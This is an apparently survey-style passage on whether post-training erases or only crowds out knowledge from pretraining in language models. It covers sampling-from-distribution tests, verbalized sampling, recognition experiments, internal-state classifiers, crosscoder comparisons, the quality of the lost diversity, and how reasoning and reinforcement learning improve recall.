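More cautious models could withhold much more. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the test, at 4%, meaning that 4% of its responses that weren't correct were wrong answers and the rest were partial answers or no answer. A model with that rate and a hypothetical accuracy of 60% would decline or partly answer about 38% of the questions. With k at 32%, it would withhold about 17% of what it knew. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

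These questions are hard and specialised, but familiar content should activate the known-entity signal more strongly, so models probably withhold less of it. Learning to admit ignorance also doesn't explain well why tuned models give narrow answers to open requests. A tuned model asked for a fable tells The Tortoise and the Hare rather than replying that it knows no fables.

### Training against word-for-word recitation

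Developers may also train a model not to recite well-known texts, such as song lyrics, word for word. They can use training examples that answer requests for the text with a refusal or a short summary, or reward responses that paraphrase. The text can remain in the weights after this training.

The evidence here is especially thin, as it is hard to find public figures on how often current models decline to recite texts, or how often they wrongly decline to quote ones that anyone may copy. The effect on coverage also depends on what the model offers instead. A model that summarises a famous poem still covers it, though the reader doesn't get the wording, but the poem is missing from coverage if the model won't discuss it at all.

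## Tests of whether missing content is erased or only unsaid

An answer that never appears in a tuned model's samples may have been erased, or it may only have become very improbable. To find out which, researchers have asked models to describe the range of answers or to list many at once, tested whether models recognise answers they no longer give, and examined their internal states. Most of the results suggest that tuned models still contain much of what they rarely produce. It is less clear whether tuning caused this gap between what models contain and what they produce, because several of the tests leave out the base model.

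All of these tests are better at ruling out erasure than at confirming it. If a new prompt brings out an answer that the prompt didn't supply, the model must have had it. If every prompt fails, the answer may be gone, or testers may not have found the right prompt.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Suppose a tuned model always tells The Tortoise and the Hare, but can correctly estimate how often people choose each of the five fables. It would still have the knowledge, and the fault would be in how it picks an answer. Jang, Kim and Lee looked for this kind of gap in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o for a single answer 200 times and counted the answers. They also asked it to give the whole distribution in one reply, either as a list of examples or as probabilities. They scored both by total variation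 distance from the target, where 0 is a perfect match.

The five tasks were an even choice among the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin flip, a 70–30 choice between two options, and two uneven choices among five options. Eight prompts asked for one answer at a time. One of them named the bias and told the model to counteract it, and another supplied 20 examples in the right proportions. The average distance for these eight prompts ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, compared with 0.03 for both prompts that asked for the whole distribution.

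One of the failed prompts was to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose an option. On the 70–30 task, the model's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always chose the first option, which covered everything up to 0.70. On two of the five-option tasks, the model usually didn't use the number it had just written.

These tasks can't show that knowledge from pretraining survived, because the prompts state the target. If the prompt asks for A 70% of the time and B 30%, the model can describe the distribution by repeating those figures. When Jang and colleagues swapped the two percentages, the model's single answer changed from A to B, so it was evidently using the instruction. The result does show that a model can fail to sample from a distribution even when the prompt states it.

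Even the successful lists weren't random draws. The order was almost the same across ten lists of 20 items, and for the coin the model tended to alternate heads and tails. When the prompt asked for a list of one item, the original failure returned.

When two newer models were each asked 200 times for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers. A truly random process would give about 87 different numbers. Both models could write out a stated distribution almost perfectly.

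### Whether post-training causes the sampling failure

Jang and colleagues ran the one-at-a-time test on three base models and the instruct models built on them.

| Model | Average distance, base | Average distance, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't reliable samplers either, and all three did badly on both uneven five-option tasks. Tuning made their sampling worse, even for Mistral, whose developer describes its tuning as SFT without RLHF.

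In OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RL with verifiable rewards. SFT and DPO each account for a little over 40% of the rise. Since each stage builds on the last, these shares don't show what DPO would have done without SFT.

Jang and colleagues checked whether more training of any kind would have the same effect by testing Qwen2.5-Coder, which comes from the same base model as Qwen2.5's instruct version but had trillions more tokens of pretraining instead of instruction tuning. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruct model's was 0.540. Continued pretraining evidently doesn't damage sampling the way instruction tuning does.

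They also varied the size of the tuning update. Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's gives the change from tuning. Adding α times that change to the base weights gives a partly tuned model if α is between 0 and 1, or an over-tuned one if α is above 1.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
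| Qwen2.5, base to instruct | 0.198 | 0.291 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

In this experiment, every version got the same plain-text prompt with three examples, which avoids the usual mismatch between base and tuned models' prompts. About three-quarters of Qwen's gap and nearly all of OLMo-2's remained, so most of the failure on these tasks comes from the weights, not the chat format.

The scaling experiment can't show whether the tuned model retains the base model's knowledge, because any good results at α = 0 come from the base model's weights. Llama provides slightly more direct evidence. When asked for a list of 20 items, the base version had an average distance of 0.08 and the instruct version 0.06. The ability to lay out a distribution survived tuning, although the prompt again stated the target.

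### Opinion surveys as a test of knowledge

Jang and colleagues provide better evidence that the knowledge survives, using 100 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American pollster. Their prompts don't state the survey results, so the model has to supply them. In the usual method for simulating a survey, GPT-4o answers each question as 100 different people, each with a given age, sex, race, education, income and party. In the alternative, a single prompt asks what share of the population would choose each of the five options.

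The simulated people's combined answers were an average distance of 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 for the direct description. Simulating people who matched the actual respondents didn't help (0.48). Three smaller open models also did worse with simulated people (0.44 to 0.53) than with direct descriptions (0.24 to 0.29). Part of the problem is that each simulated person's answers hardly varied. When Jang and colleagues repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, 57 of them produced the same answer every time.

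A distance of 0.22 is still a substantial error. Some of the advantage may come from hedging, since almost any reasonable spread over five options will beat one repeated answer. But the model did better by describing than by simulating even on the 25 questions it described worst (0.34 against 0.49). The survey test also had no base model, so it shows that the tuned models contain more information than their individual answers reveal, but it doesn't show that tuning caused the difference.

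Changing the wording can bring out some of the missing variety. Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and rephrased the questions from call to call, which lowered GPT-4o's distance from 0.46 to 0.36. The added variety wasn't just noise. For Qwen3-8B, the distance between the combined answers and the distribution the model gave when asked to describe the population fell from 0.51 to 0.29, leaving the answers closer to that description than to an even spread (0.36).

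Rephrasing also made answers more varied on open questions, which have no options to shuffle. When Qwen3-8B had to name a simulated person's city of residence, using ten wordings of the question raised the entropy of its answers from 0.38 to 2.37 nats, equivalent to going from about 1.5 equally likely cities to about 11. Varying only the spacing and punctuation barely changed the entropy. The model may still have a favourite city for each wording, since ten wordings with ten different fixed answers would give an entropy of 2.3 nats. But the weights clearly held cities that the original question almost never produced, as we would expect from crowding out.

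### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, is a general prompting method based on this idea. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke, then picks one of the five according to those probabilities. The method requires no training or access to the model's internals.

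To explain why asking for several replies can increase variety, Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that always gives its single most likely reply. When asked for one joke, it gives one stock joke. When asked for five, it gives a list, and picking from the list at random gives each joke a 20% chance. If the model also states a probability for each joke, the picks can be weighted accordingly, so they could in principle match the base model's proportions. The proof of this last point assumes that the model lists every possible response and states the right probabilities, so experiments are needed to show whether the method recovers the base model's distribution in practice.

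The experiments covered poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses to each prompt. The table gives embedding distance as a percentage, averaged over the models tested.

| Task | One response at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a plain list provided 59% of the improvement for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. Human judges, who rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), ranked the methods in the same order. For jokes, the average ratings were 1.83 for single responses, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities.

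The probabilities that verbalized sampling asks for may add nothing to coverage. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers, and counted how many of the valid answers to simple questions each prompt produced.

| Model and prompt | Coverage after 10 answers | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, all answers | 48.0% | 92.4% | 96.5% |
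| Llama 8B, verbalized sampling | 44.1% | 89.3% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o, all answers | 48.2% | 92.8% | 94.1% |
| GPT-4o, verbalized sampling | 44.5% | 77.6% | 92.0% |

GPT-4o was extensively tuned and still produced 94% of the valid answers when asked for all of them, so tuning can't have erased those answers. These were simple questions, though, and the remaining 6% could be answers that the model never learned, has lost, or still knows but didn't give in response to the prompt.

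A list is also a poor guide to how likely the model is to give each answer, as West and Potts found with random numbers. "The Lion and the Mouse" could appear in every list of five fables but almost never when someone asks for a single fable.

Zhang and colleagues also compared poems from Tülu 3 70B with those from its base model. After preference training, the model had about 24% of the base model's diversity when prompted for one poem at a time. Verbalized sampling raised this to 67% with the same tuned weights, which is good evidence that much of the lost variety was still available. The remaining third may be gone, may be out of reach of this prompt, or may have consisted of poor or incoherent poems.

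Another test compares a model's stated probabilities with what it learned in pretraining. Nobody outside the developers can inspect the training data of most commercial models, so Zhang and colleagues used the frequency of US state names in RedPajama as a substitute. They argue that a model's stated probabilities approximate the distribution it learned. A close match would be hard to interpret, because a model could derive similar figures from the states' populations without drawing on how often it had read each name. Individual replies can also be far off. One example in the paper gives Alaska 17% and South Dakota 11%, which can hardly be their shares of mentions on the web.

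### Recognising a view that the model no longer expresses

People can often recognise a name they can't recall, and models can be tested for a similar gap. If a tuned model no longer gives an answer but can still pick it out, tuning has probably affected the model's output more than its knowledge. Dierking and colleagues applied this test to opposing values, using nearly 3,000 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each side of a value such as comfort with uncertainty.

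In one test, researchers trained models to favour one side and then gave them new questions with three kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt showed which side the model took by default. A steering prompt told it to answer from a particular side. A recognition prompt described a side and asked which of two answers expressed it. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model got it right for both sides.

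| Llama 3.1 | Chooses the trained side by default | Steerable | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

One-sided training thus weakened the model's ability to recognize what the other side would say, as well as its ability to say it. On its face, the model seems to have lost this knowledge.

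The scores after SFT are too low for that explanation. A model that guessed separately for each side would get both right 25% of the time, while one that ignored the description would pick the same answer both times and always fail. Scores of 0.9% and 11% suggest that the model had mostly learned to pick the trained side's answer regardless of the prompt.

The models' free-form answers also suggest that the untrained side was still available. Dierking and colleagues told the models to argue for that side in their own words, and another language model rated the results from 1 to 7 (4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side). The average fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 after, so the models still leaned towards the requested side, although they almost never picked its answer in the multiple-choice test.

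The last row of the table comes from a second round of training on recognition questions alone. This round included no steering prompts, but steerability recovered within a few updates, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The recovery was almost as strong for work and family questions, which neither round had included. The second round can't have taught the models the answers to those questions, so it probably restored access to something they still had.

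Recognition training may also have taught something new, because recognition ended up well above its starting level. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so part of the improvement may have carried over from one task to the other. After recognition training, seven of the 12 Llama models assigned less than 20% of their next-token probability to the two answer letters, which makes comparing the letters less reliable. The other five models had an average steerability of 95%, so the main result doesn't depend on those seven.

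Recognition and steerability don't always change in the same direction. In a smaller version of the experiment with political survey questions, one-sided SFT lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Dierking and colleagues say they haven't established that losing recognition causes steerability to fall.

The training was deliberately one-sided, so it is a poor guide to ordinary tuning. It also did not always start from a base model, since GPT-4.1 mini, one of the three models tested, had already been through post-training. The content was also a general point of view, which a model can work out from a description, unlike a forgotten fable.

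### Classifiers that read internal states

Prompts test only what a model can put into words. Gekhman and colleagues looked instead for facts that models hold internally but don't state. They asked who a person was married to, who made a product, which record label a musician was on and who wrote a book, because such facts are hard to guess and usually have one right answer.

If a question's 1,000 sampled answers didn't include the correct one, the researchers added it. They then scored the candidates in several ways. Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability it gave the answer, or the probability it gave the word "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from the classifier mentioned earlier, which took as input the model's hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. The classifier was trained on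 about 2,000 separate questions, so it couldn't have learned the test answers from its training data.

Knowledge of a fact is measured as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher. One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The sampled and added answers included two right ones and four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero, and its probabilities ordered only three of the eight pairs correctly. The classifier ordered all eight correctly and scored "Volvo Buses" highest.

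Across the three models, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the internal score than with the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. As noted earlier, the classifier ranked an unsampled true answer first on 9% of questions. That share falls to 7.2% when it includes only questions where no other correct wording had been sampled and the true answer had a probability below 1%.

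Luck could explain some of these cases. All 1,000 answers were wrong on 56% of the questions, and the 9% is about one in six of those. A random ranking would put the true answer first 17% of the time if a question had five different wrong answers, but only 1% of the time if it had 100. Style might also have helped the classifier, because the true answer came from a database and the wrong ones came from the model. But the classifier also did better on answers the models had produced themselves, so these problems probably don't explain everything.

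A high internal score shows that the model can recognise an answer once someone supplies it, which is easier than recalling it. Choosing the sample that the classifier scored highest out of 1,000 raised accuracy from 21% to only 24%. Adding the true answer to the candidates would have raised it to 32%, but a user wouldn't have that answer to add.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results don't show whether tuning hid these facts. A control would repeat the procedure on each base model. If an answer appeared in the base model's samples but not in the tuned model's, and the classifier still ranked it first in the tuned model, that would be strong evidence of crowding out.

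### Comparing features before and after chat tuning

Another approach compares the two models' internal features directly. A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder, described earlier, to two models at once. It learns a shared list of features and gives each one a separate direction in the base model and in the chat model. The lengths of the two directions, b and c, show how much each model uses the feature:

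Δ = ½ × (1 + (c − b) / max(c, b)).

Δ is 1 for a feature that only the chat model uses, 0.5 for one equally strong in both models, and 0 for one that only the base model uses. If tuning had halved a feature's strength, Δ would be 0.25. So in principle, a crosscoder could show whether tuning had removed a concept or only weakened it.

In practice, the measure can be badly wrong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but many were also present in the base model. The training penalty sometimes shrank a weak base-model direction to zero. In other cases, the base model represented the same concept through a different combination of features. An improved training method mostly avoided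 both errors. The features it attributed to chat tuning included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

Minder and colleagues focused on what tuning adds, so their results don't show what it removes. But the standard method's penalty applies equally to both models, so the same errors could make a feature that survived tuning look erased.

Later work has tried to make differences easier to find. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each model from the start and found that this isolates differences better than the standard design. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten models with narrow fine-tuning. Its own method found features connected to the trained behaviour in all ten, while two versions of the type of crosscoder that Minder and colleagues recommended found them in only four or five.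 A comparison that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

Feature comparisons are also better suited to finding new habits, such as refusal, than to listing lost facts, because a feature is not the same as a remembered item. A chat model could keep its features for lions, mice and gratitude but lose the connections that let it tell "The Lion and the Mouse". It could also keep both the features and the connections and produce "The Tortoise and the Hare" instead.

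### How the tests bear on each explanation

These tests mainly distinguish erasure from crowding out. Detecting withholding also requires checking whether the model declines or gives a different answer. In Dierking and colleagues' experiment, the model refused to follow the instruction in only a small share of the failures.

| Test | Erased | Crowded out | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a distribution stated in the prompt | No evidence, because the prompt supplies the content | Shows that sampling can fail without any loss of knowledge | Not tested |
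| Describing survey results | Evidence against, for knowledge of how opinions divide | Supported, but without a base model for comparison | Unlikely, since the models answered |
| Asking for a list, with or without probabilities | Ruled out for every item that appears | Strongly supported where single answers rarely include the item | Unlikely for items that appear |
| Recognition, and brief training to restore it | Evidence against, since access returned quickly, even on new topics | Supported, though the training may have taught something new | A small share of failures |
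| Classifiers on internal states | Evidence against, for the facts ranked correctly | Possible, but the base model may have had the same gap | Unlikely, since the models gave wrong answers |
| Comparing features of base and chat models | Undecided, because methods can misplace or miss features | Undecided | Finds features for refusal, but not what they hold back |

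## Narrowing that is no loss, and gaps that tuning did not cause

There are three main reasons to doubt that tuning makes a model lose much useful content. First, much of a base model's variety consists of wrong or useless answers. Second, one long answer from a tuned model can contain what a base model spreads over several. Third, base models leave out valid items too. The evidence for the first two is good on some tasks, but it is weaker for the third. None of them does much to explain why a tuned model keeps telling the same joke when asked for one.

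### Variety that consisted of wrong answers

If a base model gives nine different answers to a maths problem and the tuned version always gives the right one, the output has narrowed but nobody has lost anything. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of Olmo 3's narrowing was of this kind. On six tasks whose answers a program can check, they measured the embedding distance between responses among all 16 responses to a prompt, and again among only the correct ones, if there were at least two. They then compared how far each distance fell after tuning:

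share that persists = drop among correct responses / drop among all responses.

In a made-up case, tuning lowers the distance among all responses from 0.40 to 0.20 and the distance among correct responses from 0.30 to 0.20. The drop among correct responses is half the overall drop, and the other half comes from removing errors.

| Task | Share of the drop that persists among correct responses |
|---|---|
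| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% |
| Maths (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

Most of the variety lost on the programming tasks was in wrong programs, but very little of the variety lost on IFEval was in wrong responses. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that narrowing is partly quality control and partly a real loss, in proportions that depend on the task.

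IFEval is the closest of the six to an open request, because its checker tests only whether a response follows rules such as a word limit, and these rules often leave the content fairly open. The 83% may be too high, because the checker would count a base model's rambling response as correct if it stayed within the word limit.

The HumanEval figure may be too low, since text embeddings can miss differences in how programs solve a problem. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs and found an average distance of 0.53 for Olmo 3 Think on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base model on MBPP. This suggests that the tuned model's programs are more alike, but the two figures come from different sets of problems. Greater similarity would not matter to someone who needs only one working function.

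Narrowing among correct answers can still be a disadvantage when a user draws many samples. On HumanEval, Olmo 3 Think was right more often than the Instruct model on a single attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but solved fewer problems within 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%). HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap at 16 attempts is about four problems.

Karouzos and colleagues also link variety among correct solutions to gains from majority voting, which takes the most common final answer from several attempts. Of two models that were each right about 49% of the time on algebra problems, the one with twice as much variety among its correct solutions gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. But correct solutions all count as votes for the same answer, however they reach it, so the larger gain probably came from wrong answers that were more scattered and therefore less likely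 to win the vote.

Nobody can run this decomposition on stories or questions about values, because no program can check which responses are correct. Karouzos and colleagues think the loss matters most on these tasks. On PRISM, a set of contested questions, the Think line lost 78% of the base model's embedding distance.

Another way to allow for quality is to count only the distinct outputs that are good enough to use. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, wrote 108 programming prompts that describe a program's input but let the model decide what the program does with it. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs on every test. The basic version of their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of distinct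 valid programs divided by the number of attempts (32 per prompt). For 100 story prompts, a language model judged both quality and similarity.

Tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 scored higher than the base models on both tasks, and models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than those with only SFT. Preference-tuned models scored much lower than base models on the programming task when diversity was measured with embeddings, ignoring quality. The ranking reversed mainly because base models often wrote programs that didn't run. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did. That comparison left out the base models, so it doesn't show how varied their valid programs were.

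These results show that tuned models can give a user more usable variety from a fixed number of attempts because they fail less often. Suppose one model writes eight valid programs in 32 attempts, all different, and another writes 32 valid programs, of which 12 are different. The second is better for someone who stops after 32 attempts, but someone who can discard failures automatically and keep sampling might eventually get more distinct programs from the first.

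The prompt also matters. In Sorensen and colleagues' count of distinct valid answers, base models overtook instruct models once the prompt included three examples. Some of Shypula and colleagues' prompts had two examples, but the same two for every problem. Those examples show a base model what format to use, but not what other good answers to that problem might look like.

### Several answers in one response

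A base model asked whether a disputed claim is true may answer yes in one sample and no in the next, while a tuned model explains both sides every time. The first pattern is distributional pluralism, in which different views appear in different samples, and the second is Overton pluralism, in which a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that the shift from the first to the second, along with the removal of unhelpful answers, accounts for much of the apparent loss of diversity.

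One study compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 questions about disputed claims and 50 other open questions, such as requests for advice, with five responses to each. On the disputed claims, the average word overlap between responses was 0.36 for the chat model, compared with 0.17 for the base model. But the chat model's responses were about 11 times as long.

To check whether useful information had been lost, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base response was and how fully the chat model's answer covered it, from 1 (the base response contained completely new information) to 5 (it was redundant). On the 50 open questions, base responses with a lot of new information were mostly unhelpful, and the chat answer tended to cover the helpful ones. On the disputed claims, most base responses took one side, while most chat responses presented both.

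This is good evidence that the chat model had dropped little of value from the base model's usual answers to such questions. It is weaker evidence about rarer content. A point that appears in 10% of base responses would be missing from all five samples 59% of the time. The sampling temperature of 0.5 also favoured the base model's most common answers. And GPT-4 may have given a low helpfulness score to a short response with one unusual but good idea.

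Lake and colleagues also tested whether the chat model could do anything that the base model couldn't. They gave the base model three worked examples and a summary of the chat model's answer. On the 50 open questions, the closest of the base model's five responses overlapped with the chat model's answer about as much as two chat answers did with each other (0.33 against 0.34). This fits the view that tuning mostly selects from what the base model can already do. However, the test favored the base model, because the summary supplied much of the content and only the closest response counted.

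Combining answers works only if a response has room for several. A response to a request for one joke, one name or one fable doesn't, so if a tuned model tells The Tortoise and the Hare, it leaves out the other four fables. Lake and colleagues didn't test such requests, where tuned models repeat themselves most obviously. A user can often get several answers by asking for a list.

If a thousand people ask a tuned model whether a disputed claim is true, each may get a better answer than a base model would have given. But they will all get much the same answer, perhaps with the same examples.

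### Omissions before tuning

A tuned model's list may be incomplete because models are bad at making lists, with or without post-training. *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), tests this most directly. Each of 240 prompts gave the model 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". The model had to list every word that fitted the rule in one task, and judge each word separately in the other.

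Chen and colleagues scored both tasks with F1, which penalises missing words and wrong inclusions alike:

F1 = 2 × correct words listed / (words listed + words that fit the rule).

If five words fit the rule and a model lists four words, three of them correct, its F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. At 3 billion parameters, the instruct version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.26 for listing words and 0.60 for judging them. At 72 billion, it scored 0.48 and 0.77. When the three smaller sizes wrote the rule as a short Python program instead, the program picked out the words with an F1 of at least 0.978. So the models could express the rule accurately but were poor at using it to list words.

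All of those models were tuned, and tuning might have taught them to give short, incomplete answers. To check, Chen and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B using the same plain-text prompt with three worked examples. They also tested the instruct model in its chat format.

| Model and prompt | F1 for listing | F1 for judging | Words listed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
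| Base, plain text | 0.384 | 0.521 | 8.50 |
| Instruct, plain text | 0.382 | 0.499 | 6.78 |
| Instruct, chat format | 0.417 | 0.516 | 5.49 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning didn't cause the problem. The nearly identical scores seem to support this, but they hide a difference in coverage. On average, 4.89 of the 15 words fitted the rule. The base model's lists were much too long, and the wrong words in them lowered its score a lot. The averages imply that its lists contained roughly 53% of the right words, while the instruct model's contained 46% with the plain prompt and 44% in the chat format. Coverage may therefore have fallen a little while accuracy rose.

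A bigger problem is that these scores are close to chance. Choosing 8.5 of the 15 words at random would give an F1 of about 0.41, and choosing 6.78 would give about 0.38. With the plain prompt, neither model did better than random choice. Listing all 15 words would have scored about 0.49, more than any of the three scores. When two models both fail at a task, a tie between them is little evidence of what tuning did to either. The kind of rule probably made the task harder, because models read tokens rather than letters and often struggle with spelling.

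The result also doesn't apply to recalling familiar examples unaided, because the prompt contained every possible answer. Another test in the same study came closer to measuring recall by giving models a definition and asking for every word with that meaning. Qwen2.5's instruct models produced 23% of the synonyms in WordNet, a large dictionary database, at 3 billion parameters and 58% at 72 billion. But Chen and colleagues didn't run this test on a base model, so it can't show whether tuning caused the models to miss the other synonyms.

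The study does show how hard it is to notice an omission. When GPT-5.1 reviewed lists with two of the right words missing, it added back 64% of the missing words. But when it reviewed complete lists, it added unnecessary words to 54% of them. Chen and colleagues couldn't separate its success at finding missing words from its general tendency to add words. Asking a model to check its own list for gaps may therefore be a poor way to find omissions.

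Reasoning before answering worked much better. It raised GPT-5.1's listing score from 0.67 to 0.98 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.88 to 0.96, probably because the models could go through the words one at a time. A model can't go through everything it remembers this way, but reasoning helps with memory too.

### Recall that reasoning and reinforcement learning improve

Post-training can improve recall as well as remove content. Harmon and colleagues found that tuned models correctly answer some questions that their base models got wrong. More recent work shows that reasoning and reinforcement learning can help a model recall facts that it learned in pretraining but couldn't produce before.

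The cleanest evidence comes from models that let users turn reasoning on or off, since the weights stay the same. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on simple factual questions that require no chain of logic. With reasoning on, the models answered more questions correctly on a single attempt. They also answered more within up to 100 attempts, in some cases nearly twice as many. The models therefore used reasoning to find correct answers that repeated sampling without it had missed.

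Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less. Most of the remaining benefit seems to come from recalling related facts, which make the answer easier to find. The researchers extracted those facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain. However, reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

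Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. The gains were largest for obscure facts and for questions that reverse the order in which the source text gave the information. Frontier models had stored obscure facts nearly as often as popular ones, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Familiar content is therefore easier to recall and probably gains less from reasoning.

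Reinforcement learning can improve recall even when the model answers immediately. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three instruct models for correct answers to factual questions and tested them on other facts. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30% to 46%, OLMo-2 7B from 23% to 37% and Qwen2.5 7B from 21% to 34%. SFT on the correct answers changed Llama's score very little and raised the other two by 2 to 3 points.

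Most of the improvement came from making known answers more probable, the reverse of crowding out. After the training, one or two attempts did as well as 16 or 32 had before, but with 256 attempts the original models nearly caught up. The trained models also correctly answered 6–13% of the questions whose correct answers hadn't appeared in 128 samples before training. The training made almost no difference on SimpleQA, a harder test on which the models started at about 4–5%, presumably because they produced too few right answers to reward.

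Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, came closer to testing familiar content. They trained Qwen3-8B on facts apparently absent from its pretraining data, then tested it on different facts that occur often in pretraining text but that the model had failed to recall. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on these from zero to 10.1%, while SFT on the same data raised it to only 0.96%. Since the training facts couldn't have taught the model the test facts, it must have got better at retrieving facts it had already learned.

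As with forgetting, the result seems to depend on whether the model learns from its own current responses. SFT on correct responses that the model regenerated throughout training reached 9.6%, almost as much as reinforcement learning. SFT on a fixed set of the model's earlier responses reached only 2.4%. Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained to imitate another model's reasoning sometimes recalled fewer facts than their base models did.

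The same study compared released instruct models with their reasoning versions. On questions about medical codes, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was 24 points more accurate than its instruct model V3. A prompt that told both models to work through the hierarchy of codes, from chapter to range to procedure, cut the gap to 7.5 points. The instruct model had evidently stored many of the answers but didn't search for them in a useful order. The released models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so this comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the original gap.

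Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained models' reasoning on trivia questions. Accuracy rose by 9.9% on those questions and by 0.6% to 4.2% on four other question sets. They think developers have put too little effort into training models to reason about what they remember, compared with reasoning about mathematics.

These gains don't show that earlier tuning had hidden the facts. Yang and colleagues started from instruct models, and so did Zhang and colleagues in their training experiments. Neither team checked whether the original base models could recall the same facts, so the gaps may have existed before tuning.

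Better recall of single facts also doesn't imply wider coverage. A question about a single fact has one right answer, so a model improves by concentrating its probability on that answer. The same concentration would be harmful if the prompt had many good answers. Reasoning doesn't reliably make answers to open-ended prompts more varied either, since Olmo 3 Think's answers were mostly about as varied without it.
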